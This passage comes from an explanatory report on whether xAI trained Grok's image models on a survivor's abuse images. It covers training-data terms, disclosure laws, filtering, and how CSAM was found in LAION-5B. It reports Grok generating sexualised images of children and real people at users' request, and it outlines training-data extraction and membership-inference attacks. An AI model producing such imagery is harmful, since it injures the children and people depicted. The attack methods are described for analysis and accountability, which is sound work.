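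Doe's allegation is also about a different kind of model from Grok 4.5, which produces text. Her lawyers' press release, quoted by Ars Technica, says that her images were in "the dataset xAI used to build Grok's image and video generating capabilities". That would mean the data used to train Aurora, Grok Imagine or a later image model.

### What X and xAI allow themselves to use

People who use Grok inside X accept X's terms, and people who use the separate Grok app or website accept xAI's.

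X explains its rules on an undated help page about Grok. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, records the AI training clause from X's general terms in *License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training* (2026) and a passage from xAI's privacy policy in *Publicly available data used for model training* (2026). For Grok's app and website, xAI published *Consumer FAQs* (2025). The current contract is *Terms of Service* (2026), published under the company's latest name, SpaceXSI.

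| Document | Date | Wording on training | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's help page | Undated | X "may share" public posts, and users' inputs to and results from Grok, with xAI | Users who opt out; private accounts |
| X's terms, archived by ConductAtlas | Captured 1 October 2026 | X may use what people provide for "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models" | None in the clause |
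| xAI's *Consumer FAQs* | 12 May 2025 | xAI "may use" what people submit and Grok's responses | Users who opt out; Private Chat; business customers |
| SpaceXSI's terms | 27 October 2026 | Logged-in users choose; logged-out users grant "full rights" where the law permits | Logged-in users who decline |
| xAI's privacy policy, archived by ConductAtlas | Captured 12 July 2026 | "We use information that is publicly available on the internet to train our models" | None in the passage |

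X issued new terms on 9 October 2026, and xAI issued a new privacy policy on 11 October, so the current wording may differ from the archived wording.

Only the privacy policy states that xAI does something. The others merely give the companies permission.

The opt-outs would not have helped Doe, because the account holder controls them. If a stranger posted her images on X or uploaded them to Grok, the stranger's settings would determine whether xAI could train on them. Even when a user has opted out, X and xAI both warn that they may train on a conversation if the user rates it, for example with the thumbs-up button.

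xAI (2025) states in its *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* that it trains on "X Public posts for over 18 year olds". The age limit presumably applies to the person posting, so it would not exclude an adult's post of a picture of a child.

The autumn 2026 documents can't establish what the rules were when xAI trained its first image models, but older documents give some indication. In 2023, X announced that it might use the information it collected to train AI (Fortune, 2023). In July 2024, X still stated on its help page that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data", but Thurrott noted at the time that X was using public posts for later stages of training. xAI released Aurora that December and Grok Imagine the following July, both after X had given itself permission to use public posts.

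### xAI's disclosure about Grok 4.5

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The first version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July. The company issued a second version, under the name SpacexAI, on 12 August, two weeks before Doe sued.

Both versions put the number of training images above one billion, the highest range on the form. The July version mentions "social media images" without naming a platform. The August version changes this to "X social media images" and adds X to the description of sites the company crawled. The company now states, without the qualifier "may", that it trained Grok 4.5 on images from X.

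In its summary, the company writes that the image data "may also encompass" pictures from users and internally generated ones. Further down, it answers "Yes" when asked whether it trained on user data and on synthetic data, and ticks "Image" for both. These answers are more definite than the earlier wording, but they don't include quantities.

xAI's answers are not unusual. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found that Meta and OpenAI also answered "Yes" to all six questions about types of source. He also points out that companies write these summaries themselves and nobody audits them.

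Grok 4.5's summary doesn't cover Aurora or Grok Imagine. xAI might well have used the same crawler and the same supply of X posts for its image generators, since collecting everything twice would be wasteful, but that is an inference. Maynard lists separate summaries for image models from Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. He also notes that developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Aurora and the first Grok Imagine both predate that cutoff, so xAI would not necessarily be breaking the rules if it hadn't published a summary for either.

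xAI had disclosed less before the EU summary. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a 2025 index that scores AI developers on openness, gave the company zero on all twenty indicators about training data. These included where the data came from, how the company processed it and whether any outsider had access to it.

### A scrape of the web

Doe's old images could have reached training this way only if a copy was on a page that xAI's crawler visited or in a collection that xAI obtained from someone else. xAI would also have had to download the picture, fail to filter it out and use it to train an image model.

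The first part of this route is well documented. Doe's images have circulated online for two decades, and xAI's crawler collected images and other content from January 2024 to June 2026. xAI also confirms using publicly available datasets, but it did not name any in the part of the EU form for listing large ones. Ars Technica found no indication that xAI had used LAION-5B.

Companies have reported finding CSAM in AI training data. NCMEC received over 12,000 such reports in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The committee did not break that figure down by company. If none of the reports came from xAI, its data may have been clean, or it may not have checked.

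There is no public evidence that xAI's crawler reached a page containing one of Doe's images, or that a dataset xAI obtained included one.

### Public posts on X

The route through X has fewer steps, because xAI doesn't need to search for the images. xAI's privacy policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, says that "Public X posts are provided by X". For an image of Doe to reach training this way, someone would have to post it publicly, X would have to pass it to xAI before removing it, and xAI's filters would have to miss it.

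In January 2026, X's safety team said that it deletes CSAM, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with police, KEYT reported. X's *California Terms of Service Report*, which covers the second half of 2024, describes automated detection that includes image-processing models. These are X's own accounts, and they don't show how much CSAM its systems miss.

There is less independent evidence that CSAM appears on X than one might expect. The Canadian Centre's 2021 mention of Twitter was not about Doe, and its reported match on X involved AI-generated pictures, not the old images of her.

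The timing of removal also matters. If X passes posts to xAI as they appear, a picture that X deletes an hour later might survive in xAI's copy. If X sends occasional batches of whatever is still online, prompt removal would keep the picture out. X's help page does not describe the timing. Its promise to remove deleted Grok conversations within 30 days does not cover posts.

X doesn't explain whether a user's opt-out stops xAI from collecting the pictures that Grok's account posted at that user's request in the winter of 2025–26. The opt-out covers each picture as a "result" of the request, but the picture was also a public post by Grok's account.

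### Pictures uploaded to Grok

If a user gave Grok an old image of Doe to alter, that file was on xAI's systems at least briefly. For it to become training data, xAI would have had to keep it, fail to recognise it as CSAM, and select it to train an image model. The user's settings would also have had to permit training, if xAI respected them.

People do upload abuse images to AI tools. The Senate committee's figures for 2025, which cover all companies, include over 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file and typed instructions to try to create AI-generated CSAM. At least 145,000 other reports were about users who engaged with or altered a CSAM file using generative AI without typing instructions.

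xAI itself made more than 135,000 reports to NCMEC that year. NCMEC at first judged over 90 percent of them unusable because they contained too little information about the user. Its staff met xAI's at the company's headquarters and eventually took the problem to X Corp., after which xAI sent the reports again with more detail. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, Fernández (2026), who runs xAI's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that by 10 January the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. Later in 2026 NCMEC told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all eight companies under scrutiny, xAI among them, had significantly improved their reporting.

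Fernández also wrote that xAI had made over 127,000 reports in 2026 by 22 April. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of more than 73,000 for 2026 that Tech Times UK took from xAI's own lawsuit. The two figures may measure different things, and the larger one might include some of the resubmitted reports.

These numbers show that xAI found a great deal of suspected child exploitation among its users, but not what happened to the files. xAI is less likely to have later trained by accident on a file it reported, because it had already recognised that file. The greater risk comes from files it never recognised, which report counts can't measure.

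Fernández's letter does not mention training data, but we can infer little from that because Grassley (2026) had asked only about NCMEC's feedback, the quality of xAI's reports and the location information in them.

### What xAI's data workers saw

The best evidence that abusive material came close to xAI's training process is from people who worked on that process. In September 2025 Business Insider published interviews with current and former xAI workers, some of whom said they had encountered AI-generated CSAM. Futurism, summarising the interviews, reports that employees often came across images, videos and audio files related to CSAM.

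Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* reports that at least 12 of the workers who label and review material for xAI to improve Grok said they had encountered explicit or illegal material in that work. Staff also said that Grok had sometimes generated CSAM when users asked for it. Particle.news' *xAI Workers Describe Exposure to Explicit Material and AI-Generated CSAM* mentions an internal programme called Project Rabbit, in which workers transcribed users' conversations, many of them explicit. It also cites NCMEC's statement that xAI had filed no reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024.

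Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin later reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI gave its data team a waiver in spring 2025. It warned them that the job would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content".

Workers said in interviews that xAI had told them to flag CSAM in an internal system so that the company could quarantine it and keep it from influencing future training. This would have been unnecessary if the material could never have reached training. The instruction therefore suggests that xAI was collecting users' requests and Grok's outputs as potential training data, and that automated filters had not caught all the illegal material before workers saw it.

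The same instruction is evidence of a safeguard. If workers flagged everything they saw and the quarantine worked, the material went no further. But reviewers can only flag what they see, and no company has people look at every one of a billion images. Nobody in the interviews mentions Doe or identifies which model the material was meant for. Some of the labelling may have been for testing Grok rather than training it.

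### Grok's own pictures

Grok has produced abusive pictures that xAI could in principle have used in training. In January 2026 IWF analysts found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). For such a picture to affect a later model, xAI would have to store it, pair it with a description or rating, and train that model on it.

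A new model trained on an old model's pictures picks up the old model's habits and mistakes. If the developer repeats the process without enough fresh pictures, the results usually become less varied, because each version overproduces whatever was most typical of the last. Developers still train on generated pictures because they can choose which ones to keep. They might discard nine out of ten and train only on the one people preferred.

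xAI does this deliberately with at least some models. The August summary states that it used its own models, including Grok 4.3, to generate training data for areas where suitable examples were scarce. But making pictures to order for training is different from recycling what users asked for. The EU form treats synthetic data and user data as separate categories, so xAI's "Yes" to synthetic images is not an admission that it trained on the pictures Grok posted in the winter.

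Even if xAI had kept all of those pictures, they would have been a small part of a large dataset. The roughly 4.4 million images that Grok's account posted in nine days would make up about 0.4 percent of a dataset of one billion images, and the estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children would make up about 0.002 percent. At that scale, a single generated picture of Doe would probably have no noticeable effect, though many copies of it might.

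The proportions could be very different in fine-tuning, when developers later adjust a trained model with a much smaller set of chosen examples. X lists fine-tuning among the uses for Grok's results, and it also collects users' ratings. If xAI rewarded a model for pictures that users had rated highly, and some of those users wanted sexualised images of real people, training could push the model towards making more such images. It is not publicly known whether xAI has trained an image model in this way.

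### The filters in between

Developers usually run several checks on collected pictures before adding them to a training set. Software first drops material from users who have opted out and removes duplicates, which makes the model less likely to memorise a picture. Developers then use hash matching to look for known abuse images. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort pictures into categories, estimate whether an unfamiliar picture is sexual and whether the person in it looks like a child. Software also searches the captions for keywords, and people may review doubtful cases.

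Hash matching could catch copies of Doe's old images, but detecting a new picture made by Grok would usually require a classifier.

In the EU summary, xAI describes its measures against illegal content as "filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers". It does not name hash matching, though "filtering" could include it. Stanford CRFM's guidance for developers is more specific, giving matching against NCMEC's database as an example answer to its question about data processing. Amazon told Grassley that it scans public web data for known CSAM before training. If xAI did the same for Grok's image generators, it could say so with little downside, and that would directly answer part of Doe's claim.

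xAI's other statements are vaguer. The 2025 FAQs mention removing material "such as violent content" before training, and the October 2026 terms refer to measures to "limit undesirable training data and outputs". The safety framework is no more help. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) concentrates on malicious use, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on loss of control over AI. The input and output filters it lists are for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, and they operate after training.

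Any abusive picture that Grok posted had already passed whatever checks xAI applied to its output. If xAI screened training data with the classifier it used on Grok's output, that classifier would probably miss the picture again. A stricter or later classifier might catch it, and xAI had good reason to improve its checks after January 2026.

### California's disclosure law

A California law, AB 2013, should eventually make more of this public. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training data for any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022. The summary must cover twelve categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin. Based on those dates, the law would cover both Aurora and Grok Imagine.

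xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. It argued that its choice of data is a trade secret, so that forced disclosure amounts to the government taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague about how much a summary must contain. In xAI's view, identifying its sources more precisely than "the Internet writ large" would give away secrets. Yet its EU summary seven months later named X, users and its own crawler as sources, which makes it harder to argue that disclosure at that level of detail is ruinous.

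Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, PPC Land (2026) reported. He wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but the company needed to show that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

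xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal was still pending on 22 July, when several groups filed briefs supporting the law, among them the free-speech organisation behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Bernal's ruling leaves California free to enforce the law in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and had posted their summaries by the time Sokhansanj wrote about xAI's challenge.

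One of the July briefs, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), argues that parents care whether companies trained their children's chatbots on datasets known to contain "child pornography", the kind of concern that Doe's case raises. But it also stresses how little the law demands, since developers have to describe the kinds of data they used and where it came from but don't have to hand over the datasets. A summary could reveal that xAI trained Grok Imagine on pictures from X, but it would not list the pictures.

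## Do images of Doe made by Grok show that it was trained on her abuse?

Images of Doe made by Grok do not by themselves show that it was trained on her abuse, because Grok can make a picture of someone from a photograph that a user supplies. How strongly they support the claim about training depends mainly on how likely it is that a user supplied an image of Doe.

### The inference

The argument from Grok's pictures to its training data goes roughly like this:

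1. Grok produced images of Doe.
2. A model can depict only what its developer trained it on.
3. Therefore xAI trained Grok on images of Doe.

Reporters have not quoted Doe's lawyers making the argument in quite this form, but readers who see the two allegations together may well make it themselves. Even if the argument worked, it would fall slightly short of proving what she alleges, because the "images of Doe" in the training data could be ordinary childhood photographs.

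According to CyberScoop, the complaint says that xAI, using Grok, "has generated images depicting Plaintiff and the child pornography series". The mention of the series suggests that the new images resemble particular older ones in more than the face. The Canadian Centre reportedly identified who the images show, not which program made them.

Other tools could have made the images of Doe. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet reports that the IWF found a web page linking to AI models that reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Offenders had adapted the models to do this, and anyone could post the resulting images on X. Conversely, Lieff Cabraser alleges in the Tennessee teenagers' case that xAI licensed its image generator to other companies' apps, so an image that seems to come from an unrelated app may have come from xAI's model.

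### Pictures supplied by users

A model that accepts pictures as input can depict things that were not in its training data. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), which announced Aurora, advertised that it could "take inspiration from or directly edit user-provided images".

Grok can depict a person using a photograph it was not trained on. Another woman sued xAI in January 2026, also under the name Jane Doe. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), she posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X on 2 January and found the next morning that Grok had used it to make a picture of her in a revealing bikini. xAI cannot have trained a model on that photograph overnight. Grok could depict her because a user had pointed it to the photograph.

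Someone could have done the same with one of Jane Doe 1's old abuse images. They could also have used an ordinary childhood photograph, as in the Tennessee case, but this is less likely. They would have needed to have one, whereas the abuse images have circulated among offenders for two decades.

### How much the pictures should count

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the evidence by this ratio gives its odds afterward, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

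The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that xAI trained Grok on Doe's images. Suppose also that the chance of Grok producing a recognisable picture of her from text alone, over some period, is 2 percent if xAI trained it on her images and 0.01 percent if not, since an invented face can look like a real one by chance. Grok could also produce a picture of her from an uploaded image, and this works equally well whether or not her images were in the training data.

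| Chance that Grok makes a picture of Doe from an upload | Chance of any Grok picture of Doe, if trained on her images | Same chance, if not | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.11% | 19 | 83% |
| None | 2% | 0.01% | 200 | 98% |

When uploads are common, the picture barely raises the estimated probability that Grok was trained on images of Doe's abuse, from 20 percent to 21 percent. If records showed that nobody had supplied an image of Doe, the same picture would raise it to 98 percent. That last figure depends heavily on how rare chance resemblances are, and would fall to 83 percent if they were ten times as common.

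The Senate Judiciary Committee's figures on people who used AI to alter abuse files suggest that the top row is closer to reality. If xAI kept logs, they could show which row applies to each picture of Doe.

### Combining concepts

Even without an upload, a model can draw things it has never seen by combining concepts it learned separately. For example, xAI illustrated its Aurora announcement with a picture of an origami version of Tesla's Cybertruck pickup. To draw this, a model needs to have seen origami and the truck, but not necessarily an origami truck.

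*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to CSAM. The American legal definition has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that learned about children from ordinary photographs and about sex from adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if it was never trained on CSAM.

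For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested this with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They used automated tools to remove pictures of children from two public datasets and trained models on what remained. These models needed only a few more attempts than models trained on the unfiltered data to produce an image of a child wearing glasses, although the children looked at least six years older.

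xAI probably did train Grok on adult sexual images. Berger Montague's complaint quotes an employee boasting that Grok Imagine had "a spicy mode that can do nudity", and it would be surprising if xAI had achieved that without pictures of naked adults. Any large web collection also contains ordinary pictures of children. Grok's general ability to generate CSAM is therefore what one would expect even if its training data had contained none.

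A recognisable picture of Doe is harder to explain this way, because combining the two concepts would normally produce an invented child. To draw Doe from a written request, Grok would have to produce her face by chance or have learned it from somewhere, and a web scrape is unlikely to contain many ordinary childhood photographs of a private person. Concept combination is therefore a good reply to the argument that AI-generated CSAM shows there was CSAM in the training data, but a weak one if someone can show that Grok drew Doe without being given her picture.

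### Would filtering have prevented it?

The January lawsuit makes nearly the opposite argument about Grok's abilities. Berger Montague alleges that xAI did not use "industry standard methods of data filtration", and that if it had, "the deepfakes would never have been created". Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) summarises this as a claim that, with such filtering, Grok could not have generated the deepfakes.

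If that were right, every sexual deepfake would be evidence about xAI's training data. But one paragraph earlier, the complaint says only that OpenAI and Google filter sexual and abusive content out of their training data and that this "reduces their propensity" to generate sexual imagery, which leaves open that their models can still generate it. The complaint also repeats the sentence about deepfakes that "would never have been created" for three other safeguards: having outside experts try to defeat the model's protections, blocking harmful requests, and checking pictures before posting them. Lawyers are allowed to plead that any of the four would have been enough, but the repetition makes the sentence look less like a specific finding about training data.

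The plaintiff's own picture also does little to support the argument, because it showed her in a bikini. A filter that removed sexual and abusive content would still leave many swimwear advertisements and holiday photographs in the data, and a model trained on them would learn what a bikini looks like.

Experience with other models also counts against it. Creţu and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 trained it without the images that a classifier had rated most likely to be explicit, and that other researchers later found it could still generate explicit pictures. More drastic filtering has worked. In an earlier experiment that Creţu and colleagues describe, a team removed all pictures of people from the training data and then couldn't get the model to draw any, but few companies would sell an image generator with that limitation.

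Removing only images of children is less extreme, but the best of more than twenty detection methods that Creţu and colleagues tested found 94 percent of them. In a dataset of billions, the remaining 6 percent would be millions of images. Filtering still made the unwanted images harder to get, and it is the only one of these safeguards that could have kept Doe's images out of training.

Even if the argument had succeeded, it would have supported only part of Jane Doe 1's allegation. It would have shown that xAI left sexual content in its training data, but most of that content would presumably be lawful pictures of adults. The January plaintiffs have since revised their case. MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026) quotes an amended complaint that refers to sexual images of "real people, including children".

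### Memorisation

A near-copy of a particular photograph, made without an upload, would be much stronger evidence than a likeness, because only memorisation could plausibly explain it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) is the best-known demonstration that image models memorise pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures, and generates a new one by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if a model keeps producing almost the same picture from the same caption, it has probably memorised that picture.

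The team tested Stable Diffusion because its training images were public, so they could check the results. They chose the 350,000 most-duplicated of its 160 million training images and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. Then they looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly identical pictures and compared those pictures with the original training images.

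The researchers found 94 near-copies by measuring pixel differences and another 13 by eye. The paper gives the total as 109, although these add up to 107. Either way, the model had reproduced only about one in 3,200 of the images they considered most likely to be memorised. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the researchers were looking for duplicated images and would have missed many others.

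Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. It also reproduced three of 500 images that the researchers had chosen for being unusual, and each of those three appeared only once in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 images chosen the same way. Duplication makes memorisation far more likely but is not always necessary.

The study also shows that a model can produce a person's likeness without copying a training image. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced one that was easily recognisable but not close to any training image.

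Newer work has found more memorisation in some models. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studied autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before, much as a chatbot predicts words. The researchers recovered 698 training images from one model using only 5,000 generations, and 36 and 5 from two others. This matters for Doe's case because xAI describes Aurora as an autoregressive model too.

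The comparison has limits. The researchers gave the models part of each original picture to complete, which is easier than reproducing it from words. They also studied models trained on ImageNet, a research collection of about 1.3 million pictures, while xAI says it trained Aurora on "billions of examples from the internet". Training on a small collection usually repeats each picture many times, which makes memorisation more likely. We also can't infer how Grok Imagine works from Aurora's design.

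In 2026, image models still sometimes reproduced training images exactly or almost exactly. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) proposes a way to steer a model away from the original while it is generating a picture, and the method worked on both of the model designs tested. A developer could use such a method without retraining the model or removing anything from its training data. Models never reproduce most of their training images, and a company can suppress some of those they would otherwise reproduce. So if Grok never reproduced one of Doe's old images, that would be very weak evidence that xAI had not trained on them.

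### Two decades of copies

Duplication strongly affects memorisation, and Doe's images have circulated for a long time. If even a small fraction of the files that police have sent to NCMEC had reached Grok's training data as separate copies, her images would have been among those a model was more likely to memorise.

But those files come from suspects' devices, and offenders mostly trade CSAM in places that a company's web crawler doesn't visit. If xAI used deduplication and hash matching, they would also have removed most copies of such well-known images.

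It is also uncertain how many copies would be enough. In Stable Diffusion's training data, 100 copies amounted to a little under one image in a million. If the effect depends on the proportion of copies, a dataset of a billion images would need about 625. If it depends on the absolute number, 100 would still be enough, and a larger model might need fewer.

The size of the series could also matter because a model trained on many different photographs of the same child might learn her likeness even if it memorised none of them.

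### Membership inference

A model's behaviour can reveal that an image was in its training data even if the model doesn't reproduce the image. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) examines how to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given record was used to train it, a task called membership inference. Many membership inference tests rely on models' tendency to make smaller errors on pictures they trained on than on pictures they haven't seen.

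Two rates measure how good a test is. The true positive rate is the share of training images it correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other images it wrongly flags. On small models trained on tiny pictures, Nasr and colleagues correctly identified 71 percent of training images at a false positive rate of 1 percent. At the same false positive rate, Kowalczuk and colleagues identified 94.57 percent with an autoregressive model, while comparable tests on diffusion models identified 6.38 percent. *ICAS* (2025), another study of autoregressive image models, found that detection became easier as the models grew.

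The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If we start again from the invented 20 percent, a positive result would raise the estimate to about 96 percent with the autoregressive figure, but only to 61 percent with the diffusion figure.

Those calculations assume that the test's false positive rate on Grok would be 1 percent. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish such a rate for a commercial model. Doing so would mean training versions of the model without the image in question and measuring how often the test still came out positive. That would require the company's data and methods and would be prohibitively expensive.

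Researchers often instead test other pictures that they know the developer didn't use. Zhang and colleagues explain why this can fail. Because of quirks in training, a model that wasn't trained on a certain picture might still predict it easily half the time. The test's false positive rate for that picture would then be 50 percent, even if the test never made a mistake on any other picture the model wasn't trained on. The comparison pictures may also differ systematically from the target, for instance because they are newer.

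*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) illustrates a related problem with an imagined court case. An investigator uses a test to show that a company trained on sensitive data, and the company shows in reply that the test also flags similar items it never used. This objection is less damaging to Doe than to most plaintiffs, because if the test confused one image in her series with another, xAI would still have trained on part of the series. The objection would be damaging if the test had reacted to new pictures that Grok made of her, since xAI could have collected those after the original training.

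The best answer in recent research is to test a whole collection at once, because weak signals from individual pictures add up. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed as few as four pictures to detect that a model had trained on a collection, compared with at least 200 for diffusion models. Doe's images form a series, so this approach suits her case unusually well.

The objection applies to this method too. It compares the suspected images with similar ones that were definitely not in the training data, and Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the two groups can produce a false positive. For Doe, the ideal comparison group would be images from the same series that had never circulated, and there may be none. Zhang and colleagues argue that even unpublished material is an unsound comparison, because publishing an item can influence other things in the training data. The method's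 greater sensitivity makes it more useful for deciding where to look, but its error rate is still unknown.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first two require the owner of the data to add either randomly chosen markers or a hidden watermark before publishing it, and later test whether the model has learned them. For example, if a news site gave an article a random nine-digit number and a model ranked that number above all the others, the chance of this happening by accident would be one in a billion. Neither method can be used for photographs that offenders began circulating two decades ago. The third is to extract a substantial part of the data from the model, which in Doe's case would mean getting Grok to produce CSAM.

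### Who may run the tests

Anyone who tested Grok for Doe's images in these ways would risk committing a serious crime. Extraction would create CSAM, and membership inference requires the tester to possess the image. A good motive does not generally make either lawful for an independent researcher, which is why Creţu and colleagues studied images of children wearing glasses instead. Tests on harmless pictures can show how prone a model is to memorisation, but not whether it was trained on Doe's images.

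Criminal liability had also kept developers in the UK from testing whether their own models could make CSAM, the technology news site DIGIT reported. In November 2025 the British government proposed a "technology testing defence", which the Home Office minister David Hanson set out in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). The defence would let "authorised testers", including technology firms and child-safety charities, examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

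The proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026. A memorandum published by the UK Parliament describes it as a power for ministers to make regulations giving authorised people a defence to the relevant offences. The power therefore doesn't authorise anyone by itself, and a researcher who tested a model without permission would still risk prosecution. Only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

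The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also makes it an offence to make or possess a tool designed or adapted to generate child abuse images. It includes a defence for people who act to investigate crime or for criminal proceedings anywhere in the world. Doe's case is civil, however, and a British defence would not protect a tester from prosecution in the United States.

Authorised testing is meant to establish whether a model can generate CSAM, which a developer needs to know before releasing it, not whether the model was trained on images of Doe's abuse. Because models can combine concepts they learned separately, a model that generates CSAM may not have been trained on any CSAM, let alone on images of a particular survivor.

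## How was abuse material found in the LAION-5B dataset?

David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, found CSAM in LAION-5B by comparing its entries with hashes of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then confirmed many of the matches. Thiel published the results in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He could examine the dataset because its creators had made it public, which xAI has not done with Grok's training data.

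### What LAION-5B is

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German nonprofit, released it in 2022. Large companies had been training image models on private collections, and LAION wanted other researchers to have one of similar size.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted links to pictures along with their alt text, the description a page provides for people who can't see the picture. Their software downloaded each picture and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture, to discard pairs that didn't match. This removed about 90 percent of the original 50 billion pairs. The team released the links, the captions and some automatically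 computed scores, but not the pictures.

People who say that LAION-5B contained CSAM mean that some of its links led to CSAM. A developer who downloaded the linked images to train a model would have downloaded the CSAM too.

Schuhmann and colleagues expected some of the images to be harmful. They used CLIP to try to filter out illegal content, but kept pornography and tagged it so that users could decide whether to include it. Their classifier tagged about 3 percent of the images, or roughly 175 million. They recommended the dataset for academic research only and warned against putting models trained on it in its original form into production.

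Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run, was trained on images from LAION-5B. Its developers used the dataset's English part and two smaller selections, one of high-resolution pictures and one of pictures that software had rated attractive. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, was also one of the dataset's two sponsors.

### Earlier warnings

LAION's previous dataset, LAION-400M, was released in 2021 and had about 414 million image-text pairs. Soon afterwards, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reported that typing ordinary words into the dataset's search tool returned pornography and depictions of sexual violence.

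They also tried to test LAION's own tags. Of the entries whose captions included the word "nun", 2,761 also had a sexual term in the caption or link, and LAION's software had tagged only 273 of these as unsafe. This comparison is crude because the list of sexual terms included "hot", which appears in many innocent captions and would also match "photo" if parts of words counted. The search results are better evidence that something was wrong.

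Birhane and colleagues asked whether a model might memorise an illegal image and later reproduce it. But keyword searches can't establish that a picture is CSAM, so nobody yet knew how much of it LAION's datasets contained.

People at LAION knew their data might include links to abuse material. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove such links but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead but that they had removed the entry anyway.

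After the AI researcher Alex Champandard raised the issue publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, responded that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and "none has been found". This was weak reassurance, because most people cannot legally search for CSAM and nobody had yet published a systematic check against hash lists.

### How Thiel searched

Champandard also tipped off Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harm. Thiel began work in September 2023. He told Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that the first sample he checked produced no matches.

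Thiel relied mainly on PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, which by default accepted about five requests a second. At that speed, checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years, so he started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. LAION's decision to keep and tag pornography had left much of the CSAM in the dataset, but the tags made it easier to find.

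Microsoft's service fetched each picture, computed its hash and reported whether it matched that of a known abuse image, so the researchers did not have to look at any abuse images. They passed the matching links to the Canadian Centre, whose analysts may lawfully view such material. The analysts could rule out false matches and note any pictures in which they couldn't judge the person's age.

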